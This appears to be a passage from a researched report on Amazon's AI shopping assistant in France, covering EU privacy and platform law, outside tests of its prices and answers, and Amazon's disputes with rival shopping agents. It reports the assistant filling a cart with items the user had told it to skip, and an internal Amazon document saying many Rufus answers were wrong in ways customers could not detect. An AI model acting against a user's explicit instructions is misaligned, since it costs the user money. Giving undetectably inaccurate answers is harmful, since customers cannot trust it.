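The assistant mainly adds conversations to Amazon's customer data, and these contain people's reasons for buying things and their plans for later. A note of a nephew's July birthday saves the customer some effort and gives Amazon an opportunity to sell a present every year. The number of customers who have agreed to let Amazon combine their data this way is not public. Amazon gave the European Commission the acceptance rate for 2025 but removed the figure from the published report.

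## What European law requires of it

Amazon asks its European customers for permission to combine their data because EU law requires it to ask. Four EU laws apply to the assistant, each to a different part of what it does. Three of them predate ChatGPT's release in November 2022, so applying them to a shopping chatbot takes some interpretation. No court or regulator has yet ruled on Amazon's assistant.

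| Law | Main duty here | Who enforces it against Amazon | Maximum fine, as a share of worldwide turnover |
|---|---|---|---|
| General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) | Have a legal basis for using personal data and respect customers' rights | Usually Luxembourg's data protection authority | 4% |
| Digital Markets Act (DMA) | Get consent before combining store data with data from other services | European Commission | 10% |
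| Digital Services Act (DSA) | Offer recommendations that don't use profiling | European Commission | 6% |
| AI Act | Tell people they are dealing with an AI | National authorities | 3% |

### Legal bases and customers' rights

The GDPR, which has applied since May 2018, lets a company use personal data only if it has one of six legal bases. An online shop normally relies on its contract with the customer, its own legitimate interests, or the customer's consent.

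Amazon can rely on its contract with a customer to process the data needed to deliver a parcel, and probably to search the order history when the customer asks for the usual dog treats. The contract is a weaker basis for suggestions the customer didn't request. In a 2023 judgment about Facebook, the EU Court of Justice held that a company can rely on the contract only for processing that is objectively indispensable to the service it has promised. The Court doubted that personalised content on a social network met that standard.

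To rely on legitimate interests, a company must pass a three-part test. It must have a lawful interest, such as selling more goods. It must need the data for that purpose, meaning no less intrusive method would work equally well. And the customer's rights must not outweigh the interest.

Amazon failed this test with the behavioural advertising it ran before it switched to asking for consent. Luxembourg's Administrative Court confirmed in March 2026 that the company had no valid basis for that advertising. According to PPC Land (2026), the court reasoned that a less intrusive method evidently existed, because Amazon had already made the switch and had not argued that consent served its business less well.

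That judgment strongly suggests that Amazon would need users' consent to choose ads based on their conversations with the assistant. The court did not rule on product suggestions inside Amazon's own store, and a shop has a better case for using last month's order to suggest a refill than for using it to show an ad on another service.

The GDPR also gives customers rights that don't depend on which menus Amazon provides, and Amazon normally has one month to answer a request. Under the right of access, customers can ask for a copy of their personal data, which should include inferences about them, because a guess about an identified person is also personal data. A French customer could therefore ask for the kind of entry that Americans see on About You, even if Amazon.fr has no such page.

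Customers can have Amazon erase their data when it no longer needs the data, or when they withdraw their consent and Amazon has no other legal basis for keeping it. Amazon must still keep records required by law, such as invoices. For example, it might have to delete a note of a nephew's birthday but keep the invoice for a building set bought for him.

People have the right to object when a company relies on legitimate interests to process their personal data. The company must then stop processing it unless it can show compelling reasons to continue. If the purpose is direct marketing, including related profiling, the company must always stop. The law is unsettled on whether a suggestion in the middle of a chat counts as direct marketing. Amazon could reasonably argue that it doesn't when the customer has just asked what to buy.

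### When an order counts as health data

The GDPR has a stricter rule for sensitive data, which includes data about health, religion, political opinions and sexual orientation. A company may not use such data unless an exception applies. For a shop, the most important exception is explicit consent, which requires the customer to state clearly that they agree to the particular use.

The rule clearly applies when a customer tells the assistant that they have diabetes. Orders are harder to classify because customers don't state an illness when they buy something. The leading case on this question concerns Amazon's marketplace.

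The owner of Lindenapotheke, a German pharmacy, had sold pharmacy-only medicines on Amazon since 2017. A competing pharmacist sued to stop the sales until customers could consent in advance to the use of their health data. The EU Court of Justice held that the name, delivery address and product details in such an order are health data, even when the medicine needs no prescription, according to its press release *Judgment of the Court in Case C-21/23* (2024).

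The Court reasoned that an order links a person to a medicine and its uses, which allows deductions about that person's health. These deductions don't have to be certain, so the data count as health data even though the customer may be buying the medicine for somebody else. The law firm Bird & Bird points out that the Court's Advocate General, who advises it before judgment, had taken the opposite view.

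The case then returned to Germany, where the Bundesgerichtshof, the country's highest civil court, issued two parallel judgments on 27 March 2025. In one, *Arzneimittelbestelldaten II* (2025), it held that ordering these medicines through a pharmacist's Amazon account involves processing health data. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2025) describes the other judgment and notes that Amazon stored the customers' data during registration or purchase, with no step for obtaining their consent.

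The defendants in Germany were pharmacists, so neither court decided what Amazon itself may do with the orders. French law allows only pharmacies to sell medicines, so the same situation is less likely on Amazon.fr. But French customers buy pregnancy tests and blood sugar meters online, and these reveal at least as much about a person's health as a packet of painkillers does.

The Court ruled on pharmacy-only medicines and did not say how far its reasoning extends to other goods. A blood sugar meter seems very close to the German case, since hardly anyone buys one without a medical reason. Vitamins are less clear, and oat milk is very weak evidence of an allergy.

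Whether orders count as health data matters more in practice now that the assistant can search years of them and use what it finds in a written answer. If some of those orders are health data, Amazon needs an exception to use them this way. Amazon advises American customers not to share sensitive data with Alexa, but a warning to customers is not one of the exceptions. The French launch coverage describes no separate consent for health data, though Amazon may ask for it elsewhere or filter out such orders.

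### Joining Alexa data to the store

The Digital Markets Act (DMA) places extra duties on very large companies, which it calls gatekeepers, in the core services for which the Commission has designated them. Amazon's designations cover its marketplace and its advertising business, but not Alexa.

Under Article 5(2) of the DMA, a gatekeeper needs consent to combine personal data from a core service with data from its other services. It also needs consent to use personal data from the core service in services it provides separately, or to use their data in the core service. These rules therefore cover data shared between Amazon's marketplace and Alexa even if only the marketplace is designated.

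Amazon needs consent to bring Alexa data into the marketplace, as the assistant does in the dishwasher example when it takes the machine's make from an earlier conversation with an Echo. Amazon also needs consent when an Echo uses someone's purchase history.

The GDPR's legal bases other than consent are of little use to Amazon here. Article 5(2) of the Digital Markets Act allows Amazon to rely on legal obligations, protecting someone's life and tasks in the public interest, but not on a contract or legitimate interests. Amazon therefore can't justify the link by arguing that customers expect an assistant with a shared memory. In its compliance report, Amazon says that customer service, identity checks and fraud protection don't require consent, but it doesn't list shopping advice among them.

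What customers type to the assistant could count as store data or as Alexa data. Amazon would need consent under the DMA to combine it with past orders only if it counted as Alexa data. Store data would still need a legal basis under the GDPR.

Amazon has good arguments for treating the assistant as part of the store. The assistant replaced Rufus, works inside the shopping app and recommends goods sold there. In an annex to its report, Amazon (2026) quotes the Commission's designation decision, which describes Amazon's own retail business as part of "an integrated ‘Amazon Store’ experience" for customers. A feature for finding products fits that description at least as well as the retail business does.

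The Alexa name and the memory the assistant shares with other devices support the other view. Le Recul consulted the Alexa terms to find out what Amazon keeps. The Commission hasn't said which view is right, so the classification is an open question and not evidence of a breach.

Whichever view is correct, the Alexa terms can't replace the consent prompt, because consent under the GDPR has to be separate from a general acceptance of terms. A customer who has declined to share store data with Alexa doesn't consent to the sharing by using Alexa.

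### The consent that Amazon.fr asks for

Everyone who uses the assistant must sign in, so Amazon should have shown all of them the store prompt, which lets them accept, decline or customise. If someone declines, Amazon waits a year before asking again because the DMA allows only one new request in that time.

Amazon says in its report that the consent is freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous, as the GDPR requires.

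Wolters Kluwer's *Amazon's DMA Compliance Workshop*, a legal commentary on a public meeting in 2024, is more sceptical. It describes a yellow "accept" button beside a plain "decline" button. When a representative of BEUC, the European consumer organisation, asked about the design, Amazon acknowledged that it had modelled the prompts on cookie banners. The commentary suggests that data protection authorities might view that model less favourably than Amazon does.

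Consent has to be specific and informed. Amazon may therefore also need new consent from customers who accepted its prompts before the launch, if the assistant uses their data in ways the old prompt didn't explain. Amazon began using the prompts by March 2024, more than two years before French customers could talk to this assistant. Someone who clicked "Accept" then agreed to a more personal store. They might have expected better product suggestions, but probably not answers that draw on a conversation in their kitchen. Amazon's report gives an expiry date for refusals but none for acceptances.

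Customers who refuse must also get an equivalent but less personalised service. The Commission fined Meta €200 million in April 2025 for failing to offer this on Facebook and Instagram. Amazon's position looks stronger on this point, because it didn't make data sharing a condition at launch.

### Recommendations without profiling

The DSA imposes additional duties on platforms with more than 45 million users a month in the EU. The Commission designated Amazon's EU store as one of these very large platforms on 25 April 2023, according to Amazon's *Audit Implementation Report* (2025). Amazon challenged the designation, but the EU's General Court dismissed the challenge in November 2025.

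Under Article 38, such a platform must offer at least one option that doesn't use profiling for each of its recommender systems. Article 27 requires platforms to explain the main criteria behind their recommendations in their terms and conditions. In July 2024, the Commission asked Amazon for information about its compliance with these rules, including about its recommender systems, by 26 July, as PYMNTS's *Amazon Gets 3 Weeks to Show Compliance With Digital Services Act* reported.

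The law defines a recommender system as an automated system that a platform uses to suggest specific information in its online interface or to put that information in order, including in response to a search. The definition doesn't mention chatbots, but it probably covers the assistant's choice of products. When a customer asks for a good tent and the assistant picks three from the marketplace, it is doing something very similar to a search page.

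It is less clear whether the DSA covers the text around the products. The DSA mainly concerns information that users and sellers supply to a platform, while a language model writes its own explanation of why one tent is better for a family. A court could treat the explanation as part of the recommendation or as separate content from Amazon. The distinction would make little practical difference if the DSA already covers the product choice.

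Some personalised answers involve no profiling. To find the dog treats a customer bought last month, the assistant only searches a record of purchases. Choosing a new brand because the system has concluded that the customer likes expensive food would be profiling, since it assesses the customer's preferences.

The existing opt-out from Amazon's inferences would meet Article 38 if it also applies inside the chat, which Amazon hasn't confirmed for France. If it doesn't apply there, the assistant would need its own opt-out, assuming the assistant counts as a recommender system.

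### Telling customers that it is an AI

Under Article 50(1) of the AI Act, a company that provides an AI system meant to interact directly with people must design it so that people know they are dealing with an AI. The company must make this clear by the first interaction at the latest. The duty does not apply if this would be obvious to a reasonably attentive person in that situation.

This duty has applied since 2 August 2026, more than three months before the French launch. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing other parts of the Act, chiefly the rules for high-risk systems, but left this date unchanged. It also proposed giving existing systems more time to meet a separate duty to mark AI-generated content in a form that software can detect.

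Amazon should find it easy to comply. It advertises the assistant as AI, and most French customers know Alexa as the name of a machine. The summaries above search results differ slightly because a customer can read one without starting a conversation, so Article 50(1) may not apply to them, though the marking rule could.

### Why Luxembourg leads, and when France can act

The GDPR gives most cases that cross EU borders to one lead authority, in the country where the company has its main European establishment. Amazon's is in Luxembourg. CMS's *GDPR Enforcement in Luxemburg* (2026) explains that this made the country's National Commission for Data Protection (CNPD) responsible for the case against Amazon Europe Core, the subsidiary that runs Amazon's European websites.

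A French customer can still complain to the CNIL, France's data protection authority. The CNIL passes such cases to Luxembourg's authority, helps with them and can object to the draft decision. If the authorities can't agree, a board of all the EU's data protection authorities settles the dispute.

In a recent Uber case, a French complaint also went to another country's regulator. CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026) describes how a French human rights group complained to the CNIL in 2020 on behalf of more than 170 drivers. Uber's European base is in Amsterdam, so the Dutch authority imposed a fine of nearly €825 million, in cooperation with the CNIL.

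The CNIL can act alone on cookies and other trackers because separate rules cover them. Article 82 of the French Data Protection Act requires consent before a company reads or stores information on someone's phone or computer, unless this is strictly necessary for a service the person has requested. The CNIL used this power against Fnac, a French retailer of books and electronics, and published the decision on 29 October 2026, two weeks before Amazon's launch.

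The Fnac case is the closest French precedent for a shopping app that makes recommendations. According to CNIL's *Cookies et application mobile*, the app used a tracker without consent to collect browsing history, recommend products and train its recommendation algorithm. Rijo (2026), in *CNIL fines Fnac €7m after its app tracked users who refused consent*, reports that during CNIL's inspection, officials opened the app as a new user would and clicked "Continue without accepting", but the app kept sending out a user identifier along with the products they viewed.

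Fnac argued that it needed no consent, because people who install a shop's app expect recommendations. The CNIL rejected this and treated the recommendations as commercial targeting. It fined two Fnac companies €7 million in total and gave them a month to prove that they comply, with a penalty of €10,000 for each day of delay.

*La CNIL se penche sur FNAC/Darty* (2026), by the privacy association PURR, describes the hearing on 1 October. The CNIL's rapporteur, who presents the case against the company, said that a shop needs no personal data to suggest a charger to someone looking for a phone. Recommendations based on past purchases do need such data.

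The decision doesn't settle how the law applies to Amazon's assistant. Amazon already has customers' orders on its own servers and can consult them without reading anything from a customer's phone. If the app also collects identifiers or browsing data from the phone to personalise answers, Article 82 could apply, and the CNIL would not have to wait for Luxembourg.

### Earlier decisions against Amazon

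| Authority and date | Subject | Amount | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNIL, December 2020 | Advertising cookies on Amazon.fr | €35 million | Upheld in June 2022 |
| CNPD, July 2021 | Behavioural advertising | €746 million | Fine annulled, new decision pending |
| US Federal Trade Commission and Justice Department, 2023 | Children's Alexa recordings | $25 million | Settled |
| CNIL, December 2023 | Monitoring of warehouse workers | €32 million | Reduced to €15 million in December 2025 |

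The CNIL's cookie fine against Amazon resembles the Fnac case. Amazon.fr placed advertising cookies on visitors' computers before they had agreed, and did not explain them properly. Wery (2020) notes in *Cookies* that the grounds were largely the same as for the €100 million fine Google received at the same time. The Council of State, France's highest administrative court, rejected Amazon's appeal.

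The Luxembourg case also began in France. The digital rights group La Quadrature du Net complained to the CNIL in May 2018, and the CNPD opened its investigation the following year. Amazon appealed against the 2021 decision, but the CNPD (2025) announced in March 2025 that the court of first instance had upheld it. Amazon appealed again and won its challenge to the fine a year later.

The Administrative Court annulled the fine because the CNPD had not examined whether Amazon was negligent or considered whether a milder measure would have been enough. The EU Court of Justice had ruled in December 2023 that an authority can fine a company under the GDPR only if the company acted intentionally or negligently.

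Amazon therefore owes nothing for now, but most of the findings against it stand. The court confirmed failures in the legal basis for the advertising, in the information given to customers, and in the handling of their rights of access, correction and erasure. The CNPD (2026) said Amazon had since brought its advertising practices fully into line with the relevant rules.

The CNPD could reimpose the fine in some form. In August 2026 its president, Tine Larsen, said it was preparing a new decision with the other EU authorities, according to RTL Lëtzebuerg's *No Annulatioun vu 746 Milliounen Euro Strof* (2026). The CNPD was working on negligence and proportionality, and Larsen said it was too early to give a date.

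The American case is the only one of the four about Alexa itself. The authorities accused Amazon of keeping children's voice recordings indefinitely by default and of failing to delete all transcripts when parents asked. Amazon denied breaking the law but agreed to pay and change its practices. The settlement has no legal force in France, but the complaint about leftover transcripts is relevant to any service that offers to delete a conversation.

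### Reactions to the French launch

By early December 2026, about three weeks after the launch, no authority or consumer group appears to have announced an investigation, complaint or court case over Alexa pour vos Achats. The closest is a letter from the Irish Council for Civil Liberties asking for action under the DMA over Amazon's consent prompts. According to PPC Land, the group accuses Amazon of using the DMA "to undermine GDPR protections". The letter is about the prompts in general, not the French assistant.

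Competitors could also bring a case. The EU Court of Justice held in Lindenapotheke that national law may let a business sue a competitor over a GDPR breach by treating the breach as an unfair commercial practice.

Three weeks is very little time for any of this. The privacy group noyb complained about Fnac in September 2023 and waited just over three years for the decision. La Quadrature du Net's complaint about Amazon's advertising is more than eight years old, and the CNPD still has to decide on the fine.

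## Outside checks of its prices and answers

On 28 November 2026, the day after Black Friday, Le Recul tested Amazon's promise that the assistant helps customers find the right products at the best price, and called it exaggerated.

### Five products on one day

Le Recul chose five products that Amazon itself was selling and shipping in France: the AirPods Pro 3 earphones, the JBL Flip 7 speaker, and Amazon's own Echo Dot, Kindle Paperwhite and Fire TV Stick 4K Plus. Le Recul noted each product's price and advertised discount on Amazon.fr. It then looked up Amazon's earlier prices on camelcamelcamel, a price-tracking site, and other shops' prices on idealo, a price comparison site.

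| Result | Products out of five |
|---|---|
| Cheaper at another shop that day | 2 |
| Same price at another shop | 2 |
| Clearly cheaper at Amazon | 1 |
| Cheaper at Amazon at some point in the previous year | 4 |
| Discount calculated from the highest price on record | 3 |

The three products in the last row are the Amazon devices.

Le Recul is a small site and checked only five products. Even if it had chosen them at random, the true share of products that were cheaper elsewhere could plausibly be anywhere from 5% to 85%. The sample was clearly not random, since three of the five were Amazon devices. All five are well-known products, and shops probably watch each other's prices more closely for these than for less well-known ones.

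Le Recul did not use the assistant through an account, so its check doesn't show how the assistant would have answered someone who asked whether the Echo Dot was a good buy that day. The assistant might have pointed to the price history and advised waiting.

The check is more useful as a test of the advertising. Two of the five products were cheaper elsewhere, but the French assistant couldn't have sent anyone there because it recommends only Amazon's offers.

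### The 30-day rule

Under Article 6a of the EU's Price Indication Directive, which has applied since May 2022, a shop that announces a price reduction must state its earlier price. This must generally be the lowest price the shop charged in the 30 days before the reduction began, so a shop can't raise a price for a few days and then advertise a return to the old price as a discount.

In September 2024, in a case about the German supermarket chain Aldi Süd, the EU Court of Justice held that a shop must calculate an advertised percentage discount from the product's lowest price in the previous 30 days. A shop can't meet this requirement by printing that price in small type beside a bigger discount.

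Several other prices fall outside the rule:

- **Older prices.** If a shop charged less 31 days before the reduction, that price doesn't count.
- **Other sellers' prices.** The rule concerns what the same seller charged. On a marketplace, a lower price from another seller has no effect on Amazon's own discount.
- **Recommended retail prices.** A shop may compare its price with the manufacturer's recommended price if it makes clear what the figure is. The general ban on misleading customers still applies.
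- **Prices during a series of cuts.** In France, a shop that lowers a price in several steps during one sale can calculate every discount from the price before the first cut.

Le Recul calls the discounts on the three Amazon devices inflated, but they may still be legal. Amazon may have charged the highest price throughout the 30 days before the sale, in which case that price was also the 30-day low. Amazon could also have compared the sale price with a recommended price, which it sets itself for its own devices.

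Timing also helps, because a discount that ended before 21 October doesn't count for a sale that starts on 20 November. Amazon was already discounting the Echo Dot in October.

### A 40% discount over a full year

The choice of period matters a lot. Suppose Amazon cuts the price of a speaker from €100 to €60 on 20 November and advertises 40% off. Over the previous 365 days, it charged €70 for 310 days, €55 during a 15-day summer sale, and €100 for the last 40 days.

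The lowest price in the 30 days before the sale is €100, so the advertised 40% follows the rule. The average price over the year is (310 × 70 + 15 × 55 + 40 × 100) ÷ 365, or about €73.

| Compared with | Earlier price | At €60, the speaker is |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest price in the previous 30 days | €100 | 40% cheaper |
| Average price over the year | €73 | 17% cheaper |
| Usual price over the year | €70 | 14% cheaper |
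| Lowest price in the year | €55 | 9% more expensive |

In the assistant's price history, the 30-day graph would stay at €100 and then drop to €60, so the discount would look as good as advertised. The 90-day graph would also show about 50 days at €70. Only the full-year graph would show the summer sale.

€60 is still a fair price for someone whose old speaker has just broken, though a customer who can wait until next summer may pay only €55. Le Recul considers the one-year price history the assistant's most useful tool, and I agree, because customers can use it to check a discount on the same page that advertises it.

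### What naming a best-seller proves

Le Recul was more positive about the assistant's help with choosing a product. It cites a test by the data company SmartScout on 9 November 2026. SmartScout asked the assistant about eight product categories and counted how many of the 24 best-selling brands (presumably three per category) it named. The assistant named 13, as many as ChatGPT and more than Google's Gemini.

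The test took place four days before the French launch, so it very probably used the American assistant. SmartScout also has a commercial interest in the subject. It sells market data to wholesalers and brands on Amazon, and *SmartScout Review 2026* (Mchunu, 2026) lists an "Amazon AI Scorecard" among the company's newer tools. SmartScout benefits if sellers worry about how often AI assistants mention them, although that gives it no obvious reason to favour Amazon's assistant over ChatGPT.

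The bigger problem is that the score measures whether the assistant names best-selling brands, which may not be the best ones. A brand can sell well because its products are good, but also because they are cheap, heavily advertised or already at the top of the search results. An assistant that named all 24 brands would have reproduced a best-seller list, which customers can look up without AI. If it named none of them, it might be recommending either excellent specialist brands or very poor ones.

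The tie with ChatGPT suggests that the score is a weak measure of Amazon's particular strengths. Amazon knows what its customers buy and return, yet its assistant did no better than a general chatbot at naming the most popular brands. Either the assistant made little use of the sales data or its purpose was something other than listing best-sellers, which would be reasonable. Testing whether its advice is good would require a separate measure of quality, such as laboratory results for the recommended washing machines or the share of buyers who returned them.

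A much larger study compared the assistant's recommendations with Amazon's search results. Marketplace Pulse's *Amazon's AI Doesn't Read the Rankings* reports that Autopilotbrand.com, which helps brands appear in AI answers, collected 12,810 recommendations from the American assistant in May and June 2026. The company asked 1,963 questions, such as "what is the best queen mattress?", and ran a matching ordinary search for each, such as "queen mattress".

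Autopilotbrand.com found that almost 64% of the recommended products were outside the top ten unpaid search results, and 41% didn't appear on the visible results page. This is compatible with SmartScout's result because SmartScout counted brands rather than products, and the assistant can name a famous mattress brand but pick one of its less visible models.

The study's findings on advertising are somewhat reassuring. Only 14.3% of the recommended products had an ad on the matching search page, and 83% of those also appeared there as unpaid results. About 2.4% of all recommended products therefore appeared there only as ads. However, Amazon has started selling ads inside the assistant, and the study didn't measure their effect.

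Like SmartScout's test, the study doesn't show whether a mattress from far down the results suits the customer or ranks low because few people like it. All the data came from one American account, and the company that collected them sells help with this problem.

### An audit of Rufus in six kinds of English

Three researchers at Cornell University in the United States have tested the answers more carefully, though in an older version. In *A Framework for Auditing Chatbots for Dialect-Based Quality-of-Service Harms* (2025), Harvey, Kizilcec and Koenecke examined whether Rufus worked equally well for people who write different dialects of English. Apple paid for part of the work.

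The researchers started with example questions that Amazon had published, such as whether a coffee maker is easy to clean. A program based on linguists' descriptions of dialects rewrote each question in Appalachian, Chicano, African American, Indian and Singaporean English. They also kept the original in standard American English. They then made each of the six versions less formal by removing the capital letters, then removing the punctuation, and then adding typos.

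This produced 24 versions of each question and 720 prompts, which implies 30 original questions. The researchers entered the prompts by hand in Amazon's app, using a new account and clearing the chat history each time. They counted an answer as unsure if Rufus asked for clarification or claimed not to have the information. They counted it as incorrect if it contained a factual error or, for a question about a particular product, didn't point to the relevant text on the product page.

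Rufus gave significantly more unsure answers to questions in Indian and Singaporean English than to questions in standard American English. It also gave significantly more incorrect answers to questions in African American, Indian and Singaporean English. Typos caused more problems in the dialects than in standard American English.

Rufus failed most clearly on product questions that left out "is", as speakers of African American and Singaporean English can do ("This jacket machine washable?"). It failed on 25 of 36 such questions (69%), searching for other jackets instead of answering. When the same questions included the verb, it answered 6 of 108 incorrectly (6%).

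When a question lacked "is", Rufus usually ran a search instead of answering, probably because a question without a verb looks like a list of search terms.

The contrast is striking, but the 144 prompts probably come from only six original questions, each in 24 versions. A program wrote the dialect versions, and Harvey and colleagues caution that their results show bias against text in a dialect, which may differ from how Rufus treats the people who speak it. The 6% error rate can't confirm or refute Amazon's claim of about 97% accuracy, because the researchers used a small set of questions and their own definition of a correct answer.

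None of these percentages applies to the French assistant, because the audit covered only English and Amazon has since changed the product. This type of failure is still worth checking for in France, where "Lavable en machine ?" ("Machine washable?") is an ordinary question with no verb. Anyone with an Amazon.fr account could open a jacket's product page, ask the question with and without a verb, and compare the answers.

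### Tests by journalists

For *I gave ChatGPT, Gemini, and Alexa the same school supply list*, a Tom's Guide writer asked the three assistants to shop for the items. Alexa put everything it found in the cart, including headphones and a computer mouse that the writer had told it to skip. Buying the whole cart would have cost well over $150 more than necessary. Gemini was slower but followed the instructions and found the lowest total.

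The test used only one list, and the article refers to the assistant as both Alexa and Alexa+, so the version tested may differ from the one French customers use. But the French version also fills carts, and if its scheduled orders do go through automatically, a mistake like the unwanted mouse could be repeated every month.

Two older tests produced milder criticism. Bloomberg asked several chatbots, including Rufus, what to buy a mother for Christmas, and the top suggestion was a bathrobe, according to Fortune (2025). *How to Save on Shopping with Artificial Intelligence*, a guide from AARP, the American organisation for older people, found that ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity gave fuller information than Rufus, but Rufus could be more convenient for people already shopping on Amazon.

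### Why other AI assistants struggle to check Amazon

Le Recul compared prices by hand. Another company's assistant could do this in seconds, but it would need Amazon's current prices, and Amazon has made them harder to get.

AI companies gather training data with crawlers, programs that collect web pages in bulk. In August 2025 Amazon added six more crawlers to its robots.txt, a public file that lists which parts of a website bots should avoid. The list included crawlers from Meta, Google and the French company Mistral, according to Modern Retail's *Amazon quietly blocks AI bots from Meta, Google, Huawei and more* (2025).

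Modern Retail (2025) reported that Amazon also barred ChatGPT-User that November. ChatGPT uses this program to fetch live information from websites. This ban matters more for checking prices than the earlier change, because training data are of little use for today's prices. If ChatGPT respects the ban, it can't open an Amazon page to see what a kettle costs today.

Rijo (2026) reports in *Ashley Furniture beats Walmart 66.5% to 13.4% in AI Overviews deal answers* that Gemini never cited amazon.com in a study of holiday deals. This may be because Amazon restricts Google's bots, but Google could also have other reasons for choosing its sources.

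A shopping agent can get around such restrictions by working in the customer's own browser or account, where it may look like an ordinary customer to Amazon's website. Amazon's disputes with Perplexity and Meta concern this practice.

### The lawsuit against Perplexity

Perplexity, an American AI company, makes Comet, a web browser with a built-in agent that can shop for its user. Amazon sued Perplexity on 4 November 2025, accusing it of computer fraud for failing to disclose when Comet was shopping for a real person, according to Bloomberg Law's *Amazon Sues to Stop Perplexity From Using AI Tool to Buy Stuff* (2025).

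Perplexity argues that an agent has the same permissions as the person using it, so a customer who may log in and buy a kettle may also have software do it. Amazon replies that Comet is another company's service and should identify itself and accept a business's decision not to take part, as food delivery and travel apps do. Digital Watch's *Perplexity’s Comet hits Amazon’s policy wall* adds that critics fear Amazon will use such rules to protect its own assistant from competition.

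A lower court initially granted Amazon a preliminary injunction, a temporary ban while the case continues. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western United States, lifted the ban on 4 August 2026. Law360's *9th Circ. Vacates Amazon's Block On Perplexity AI Bot* reports that the court found Amazon unlikely to win its claim under computer hacking law. The court's reasoning was close to Perplexity's argument that the user, not Perplexity, accesses the site through the agent (Rijo (2026), in *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent*).

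The court also took the view that the injunction "would impair consumer choice" (MediaPost's *Appeals Court Sides Against Amazon, Lifts Perplexity Ban* (2026)). Amazon asked the full court to reconsider and called Comet "uniquely reckless", according to Law360's *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI*. On 10 September the court left its ruling in place (MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026)).

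That ruling concerned the temporary ban, so it didn't end the lawsuit. Amazon filed an amended complaint on 21 September that relies on contract law instead of hacking law. Amazon also accuses Perplexity in the complaint of telling the appeals court something that the company's own servers contradicted, according to *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026).

The change of argument makes sense after the August ruling. Even if the customer is the one accessing the site, they have accepted Amazon's Conditions of Use, and Amazon can argue that those conditions forbid unauthorised agents. But this is an awkward argument for a shop to make, because Amazon would be implying that its own customers are breaking the contract.

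### The block on Meta's Muse

Amazon used the same conditions against Muse, a personal AI assistant that Meta released in early September 2026. Amazon asked Meta to remove Amazon's store from Muse, but Meta refused. On the evening of Sunday 20 September, Amazon began blocking Muse from its American store. Customers who sent Muse there saw a message that an "unauthorized AI agent" was violating the conditions they had agreed to.

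According to Constantin, Amazon complains that Muse doesn't identify itself while browsing, appears to capture and store customers' login details, and collects data from their accounts. Amazon also objects that such agents bypass its personalisation and show people products without regard to their shopping history.

Meta had already addressed the concern about login details when it launched Muse, saying that secure storage lets the agent use passwords and payment methods without seeing them. That doesn't answer the complaint that Muse fails to identify itself.

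Amazon also has a financial reason to keep such agents out. People who send an agent don't see the ads in the store, which are an important source of profit, as Herrera (2026) points out in *Amazon CEO says shopping agents like Meta's Muse 'not great'*. Walmart, Best Buy and Shopify, whose software runs many online shops, have agreed to work with Meta's Muse. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said in October that more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had set it up and that over a quarter of its users shopped with it.

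Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, said that month that few customers were buying much through outside agents because the experience was "still not great". He expects Alexa for Shopping to be the main agent customers use in Amazon's store (Constantin (2026), in *Alexa for Shopping hits 400m users after Amazon blocked Meta’s Muse*). Herrera reported at the end of October that Amazon had not become a Muse partner, and Le Recul wrote a month later that Amazon was still blocking rival assistants that could compare prices.

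Amazon's security argument is strongest when an agent logs in and spends money, because a shop has good reason to want to know whether a customer, an approved program or a thief is placing an order. It is much weaker for price comparison, because anyone can see the price of an Echo Dot without logging in. Checking whether another shop sells the same speaker for less doesn't require a customer's shopping history either.

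The American rulings don't bind French courts, which would apply their own law on contracts and access to computer systems. For now, French customers can compare shops' prices themselves on idealo, as Le Recul did.

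## Amazon's own figures on accuracy, use and sales

Amazon can see every question customers ask the assistant and every order they place afterwards, so it could determine much that outside testers can't, but it has published only a few totals. The harshest description of the assistant comes from an internal Amazon planning document, which Reuters reported on 13 November 2026, the day of the French launch.

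Le Recul quotes, in French, a sentence in which Amazon employees wrote that many of Rufus's answers are factually wrong or incomplete, but that customers don't have the expertise to detect the errors. They probably wrote this before the American merger in May, since they call the assistant Rufus.

### A catalogue of goods Amazon doesn't sell

The document is mainly about a proposed database called the World Product Graph, which would hold information on nearly every product on sale anywhere, whether or not Amazon stocks it. The Jerusalem Post's *Amazon plans to own international product data, battle AI shopping agents*, a reprint of the Reuters story, describes the document as a "PR/FAQ". Amazon staff use this format to pitch an idea by writing the press release they hope to publish, followed by questions and answers. This one has a release date of 1 October 2027, but Amazon drops some of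 these ideas, and Reuters couldn't establish whether it will carry out the plan.

The database is meant to fill a gap in Amazon's knowledge of how products relate to each other. Suppose a customer asks which replacement filter fits a five-year-old vacuum cleaner. The manufacturer may have a table of filters and models on its website, while the filter is listed on Amazon only as fitting "most models". An assistant that relies on the listing can only give a vague answer or guess. The employees complain in the document that customers have to leave Amazon to find this kind of information through "painstaking research" on brand websites, review sites and forums.

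With the manufacturer's table in the database, the assistant could look up the filter. Ofonagoro (2026) writes in *Amazon’s World Product Graph* that the main benefits for shoppers are comparing models and checking compatibility.

The employees also wanted to cut costs. TecStudio's *Amazon estuda catálogo de produtos de toda a internet para busca* (2026) reports that they described Rufus as expensive to run and expected better product data to let Amazon use cheaper models. That is plausible, because reading the right filter from a table takes a much less capable model than inferring it from a vague listing and some reviews.

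Amazon has commercial reasons to want the database as well. According to a 2025 Morgan Stanley report cited by Reuters, 57% of online shoppers begin researching products on Google and 16% on Amazon. Once people know which product they want, 41% of searches start on Amazon and 23% on Google. Amazon therefore trails Google at the research stage, when an assistant has the most influence over the choice. According to TecStudio, Amazon also hopes other companies' shopping agents will consult its database.

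Amazon would get some of the data directly from brands and some by crawling other retailers' websites. According to the employees, Coca-Cola and Bayer have signed up to supply data, and a trial with Procter & Gamble is planned. Reuters could not determine whether Amazon would ask permission every time it crawled a site, a sensitive question because Amazon tells other companies' bots to stay off its own pages. In the EU, a business that has invested substantially in a database can stop others from extracting a large part of it, and websites can opt out of automated data mining. A French retailer might use either right against Amazon's crawler.

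Even if Amazon builds the database, French customers may not benefit right away. Product data from American websites would help with a camera that is the same everywhere, but less with a kettle, because American and French kettles run on different voltages. Amazon would need French sources for French brands.

### How much weight the document deserves

People write a PR/FAQ to get a project approved, which gives them a reason to make the existing product look bad. The sentence about Rufus is part of an argument for spending money on better data. But its readers work at Amazon and could check it, so it is unlikely to be a complete invention. "Many" is vague, and press accounts of the document give no error rate.

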